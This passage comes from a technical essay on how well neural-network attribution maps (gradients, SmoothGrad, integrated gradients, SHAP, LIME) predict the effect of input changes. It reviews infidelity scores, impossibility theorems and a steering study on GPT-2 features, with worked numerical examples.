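The gradient exactly predicts the effect of any decrease in x up to 1, but not the effect of removing x. The average slope is exact for removal but wrong for every smaller decrease. A developer would therefore be mistaken to conclude from the zero gradient that x is irrelevant, or from the integrated gradients score of 1 that lowering x slightly would lower the output.

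### Infidelity depends on the chosen changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this kind of comparison into a single score, the infidelity measure mentioned earlier:

E[ (I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here Φ is the map, I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and E is the average over the chosen distribution of changes. The lower the infidelity, the better the map predicts the change in output. A least-squares regression of the output changes on the input changes would produce the map with the lowest infidelity.

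For f = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the best score is 0 if all the changes are small and 1/2 if the only change is removal. If half the changes lower x by 0.5 and half lower it by 2, the best score is about 0.47, almost the same as for removal alone. Large changes dominate the average because they can produce much larger squared errors, so it is worth reporting the error separately for each size of change.

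Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar maps are optimal for particular changes to the input. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for setting one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values for setting groups of features to zero with suitable probabilities. If the only change is replacing the whole input with the reference input, any map whose scores add up to the resulting change in output has an infidelity of zero. In the running example, f = 3a + b with an output of 8, this would include contribution scores of (3, 5), (8, 0) and (0, 8).

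They also compared maps on real networks by removing random squares from images, after multiplying each sensitivity map by the input.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Map optimised for these changes | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

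Before scoring a map, they multiplied it by whatever constant gave the lowest infidelity. This makes maps in different units comparable, but the score no longer tests the size of the gradient's prediction. It also hides failures, because the best constant for a useless map is close to zero, and the infidelity is then the average squared change in output. The gradient and guided backpropagation have identical scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that neither predicted much there.

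SmoothGrad improved on the gradient on all three datasets. Yeh and colleagues explain how this can happen using a function of a and b that alternates between depending only on a and only on b. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which correctly predicts that tiny changes to b have no effect. But raising b by 4 raises the output to 18. With enough noise, SmoothGrad gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this rise correctly but is wrong about tiny changes. Whether smoothing removes noise or information is disputed, and this example shows that the answer can depend on the size of the changes considered.

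Adversarial training also lowers infidelity. In another run on MNIST, it reduced the gradient's score from 2.42 to 0.36, but the optimised map's score fell proportionally more, from 0.46 to 0.06. An adversarially trained network reacts less to changes in its input, which makes all the errors smaller, so this comparison doesn't show that the gradient predicted the network's behaviour better relative to what was possible. Dividing the error by the actual change, as in the procedure above, avoids this problem. Separate evidence suggests that such training makes networks more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured departures from linearity around 10,000 ImageNet images and found that two kinds of robust training reduced them about a hundredfold.

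A small user study by Yeh and colleagues shows the benefit of optimising a map for changes that match the question being asked. They trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from a map which half a network used. With a map optimised for removing either half, people were right 88% of the time. With the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, they were right 47% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. The optimised map had an obvious advantage, since it was designed for the same question the participants had to answer.

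### Maps as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain more generally why the best map depends on the changes to the input. They show that eight common methods each fit a linear model to the network over a different set of inputs around x.

| Method | Inputs over which it fits a linear model |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | inputs extremely close to x |
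| SmoothGrad | x with random noise added |
| Gradient times input | x scaled very slightly towards zero |
| Integrated gradients, zero as reference input | x scaled towards zero by a random factor |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | x with random groups of features set to zero |

C-LIME, the eighth method, uses the same inputs as SmoothGrad. The gradient-based methods match the slopes of the two models, while the others match their outputs. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLift don't fit this description, so a tester has to decide what their scores predict before comparing them with the model's response.

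Their "no free lunch" theorem states that a linear model which fits the network well over one set of inputs must fit badly over some other set, unless the network is itself linear. How badly it must fit depends on the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over the whole input space. For f = min(x, 1) between 0 and 2, the best straight line is off by at most 0.25. The line given by the gradient at x = 2 is flat, so it has no error between 1 and 2 but an error of 1 at x = 0. The theorem shows that no map is best for every purpose, but its proof just picks an input where the fit is bad, and nobody may care about that input.

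Han and colleagues confirmed the practical consequence with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added random noise to these features, and the other methods did best when the researchers set them to zero.

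They recommend methods that recover the weights when the model is linear. For continuous data, these are the gradient, SmoothGrad, and a version of integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input. This criterion is sensible for measuring sensitivity, but standard integrated gradients fails it only because it measures contribution instead.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from a map how the output responds when one feature changes near its current value. Their main theorem covers methods whose scores are complete. It also requires that, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions, but the plain gradient isn't complete.

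The theorem also assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes being considered, and that the class of possible models can combine any local behaviour with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish models whose output rises with a feature from models whose output falls. For any rule based only on the feature's score,

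(worst-case chance of recognising a rising model) + (worst-case chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, with a chance of 1/2 for each.

For example, two models of one variable could both output 1 at the reference input x = 0 and 2 at the actual input x = 2. Near x = 2, the first model equals x and the second equals 4 − x. Completeness gives x a score of 2 − 1 = 1 in both models, although raising x would raise the first output and lower the second. The gradients at x = 2 are 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so they distinguish the two.

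Bilodeau and colleagues also study a very simple class of models, f = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models if the average of xⁿ over the reference inputs is between 1/2 and 1. That condition isn't sufficient. With n = 2 and a single reference input at 0.8, the signs differ in only about 2% of the models, because a score measured from a nearby reference input is close to a local slope. The result does hold if the reference inputs also average zero.

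The researchers used ten networks for each of eight datasets and changed one feature by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. This is surprising for the gradient, since a 10% change to one pixel is small. Rounding may have contributed, because the researchers found that changes below 1% sometimes didn't move the output at all.

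Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question exactly and then query the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether it changes by 0.01 anywhere as one feature rises by up to 0.05. If so, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Eleven random queries would then detect a change with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate that ten pixels would take roughly 20,000. Users can still use a map to help choose which features to query first.

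### How far the theorems reach

The main theorem shows that the local slope can't be inferred from an integrated gradients score. It doesn't show that the score is wrong about contribution. In the two-model example, the score of 1 is exactly how much the output differs from its value at the reference input. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that disagreement among attribution methods is unavoidable, which is more than it proves. The theorem is also a worst-case result about a whole class of models, so a trained network could be more predictable, although the experiments give little reason to rely on that.

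The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, but the gradient can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for small enough changes the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. As printed, their proposition uses one fixed size of change for all models, and that version is false. A constant function and a function that stays flat for half that distance and then climbs steeply both have a gradient of 0 at the starting point, though only the second changes over the full distance. The claim is true only if the size can depend on the model, so a user who knows nothing else about the model can't tell how large a change the gradient is reliable for.

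In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that remain possible, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. They prove that a model's gradient at one point is never informative if all that is known about the model is that it is differentiable. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, so the slope at one point reveals almost nothing about the overall trend.

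Gradients become informative if the possible models' slopes and curvature are limited enough, or if the developer attests that the explanation also holds in a region around the input. These results apply to someone who receives only the explanation, such as a rejected loan applicant. A tester with access to the model can use the finite-change test to measure how far from the input the gradient's predictions hold.

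Even with full access, one score per feature can't describe an interaction. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to 0. The two scores would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

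### Agreement and validity

A test with large changes can fail because the map is wrong or because the changed input is unlike anything in the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate these problems. They call a map faithful, for a given family of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the predicted change in output is within a chosen tolerance ξ of the actual change, so that |actual − predicted| ≤ ξ.
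- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

The paper introducing the language model Steerling-8B argues that gradients break agreement because they measure the effect of infinitely small changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent or very different. The gradient would predict this only if the model were close to linear over the whole change, which ordinary training doesn't encourage. Methods that replace words with arbitrary values break validity instead. Training with masks, as in Steerling-8B, makes a masked word a familiar input.

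By the paper's own definition, though, whether a gradient breaks agreement depends on the family of interventions and the tolerance. For f = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient agrees perfectly with the effect of every decrease in x up to 1. The paper also warns that users may be unable to tell how linear a model is, but they can find out if they can run the model and don't have only the map.

Steerling-8B's word scores are the measured effects of masking one word at a time, so they are certain to agree with a test that masks single words. Masking several words together is a stricter test. Suppose a review contains two words that each support a positive label, and the output is min(a + b, 1), where a and b are 1 when their word is present and 0 when it is masked. Masking either word alone leaves the output at 1, so both scores are 0. Adding the scores predicts that masking both words will have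 no effect, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

### Steering internal features

The same kind of comparison works inside a network, where researchers can raise or lower a feature and watch the output, which is called steering. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activity into many separate features, and studied 116 of them on film reviews.

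They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from these features, and computed attribution scores for the probes. They then steered each feature in GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the attribution scores and the steering effects. The correlations for size use the absolute values of both, while those for direction keep the signs.

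| Probe and score | Size | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Neural network probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |

(For the linear probe, gradient times input and SHAP give the same scores as integrated gradients.)

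The attribution scores weakly predicted the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. Yet for the neural network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace checking them against the model.

The direction result is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in 2,000 reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. The weights, which are the probe's gradient, don't depend on this difference, and they did predict direction. This fits the theory, since steering adds a set amount to a feature and so tests sensitivity. When Xie and Al-Moubayed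 scored each review separately and removed active features instead of steering them, SHAP's direction correlations were slightly positive, at 0.14 and 0.09.

The scores explain a probe, while the steering effects come from GPT-2. Even scores that explain the probe perfectly could be wrong about GPT-2 if GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

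*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) tests linearity in language models without a probe. It shifts individual neurons and measures how closely the change in output probability follows a straight line. The fit was worse for larger shifts and when more neurons changed together, but better in larger models, where each neuron has less influence.

### What a direct test still has to assume

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and a direct test also relies on them. The tester has to choose which output to measure, and a gradient that predicts the class score well may predict the probability badly. If the data is a table whose columns have different units, the tester also has to choose how far to change each column.

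The direction of the changes can affect the result even more. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient predicts that random noise will typically change the output only about 1/224 as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. Because this predicted effect is so small, slight curvature can make the gradient look useless on noise, although it may predict the effect of changing one object well. Large changes also bring back the problem of replacement values.

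How much error is acceptable depends on how the gradient will be used. A relative error of 0.3 might be good enough for choosing which patches to examine first, but not for telling a loan applicant how much more income would change the decision. Averages can hide how much the error varies across inputs, because a few inputs with large output changes can dominate the sums. Reporting the spread of errors across inputs, for each size of input change, lets readers judge whether the gradient is accurate enough for their purpose.
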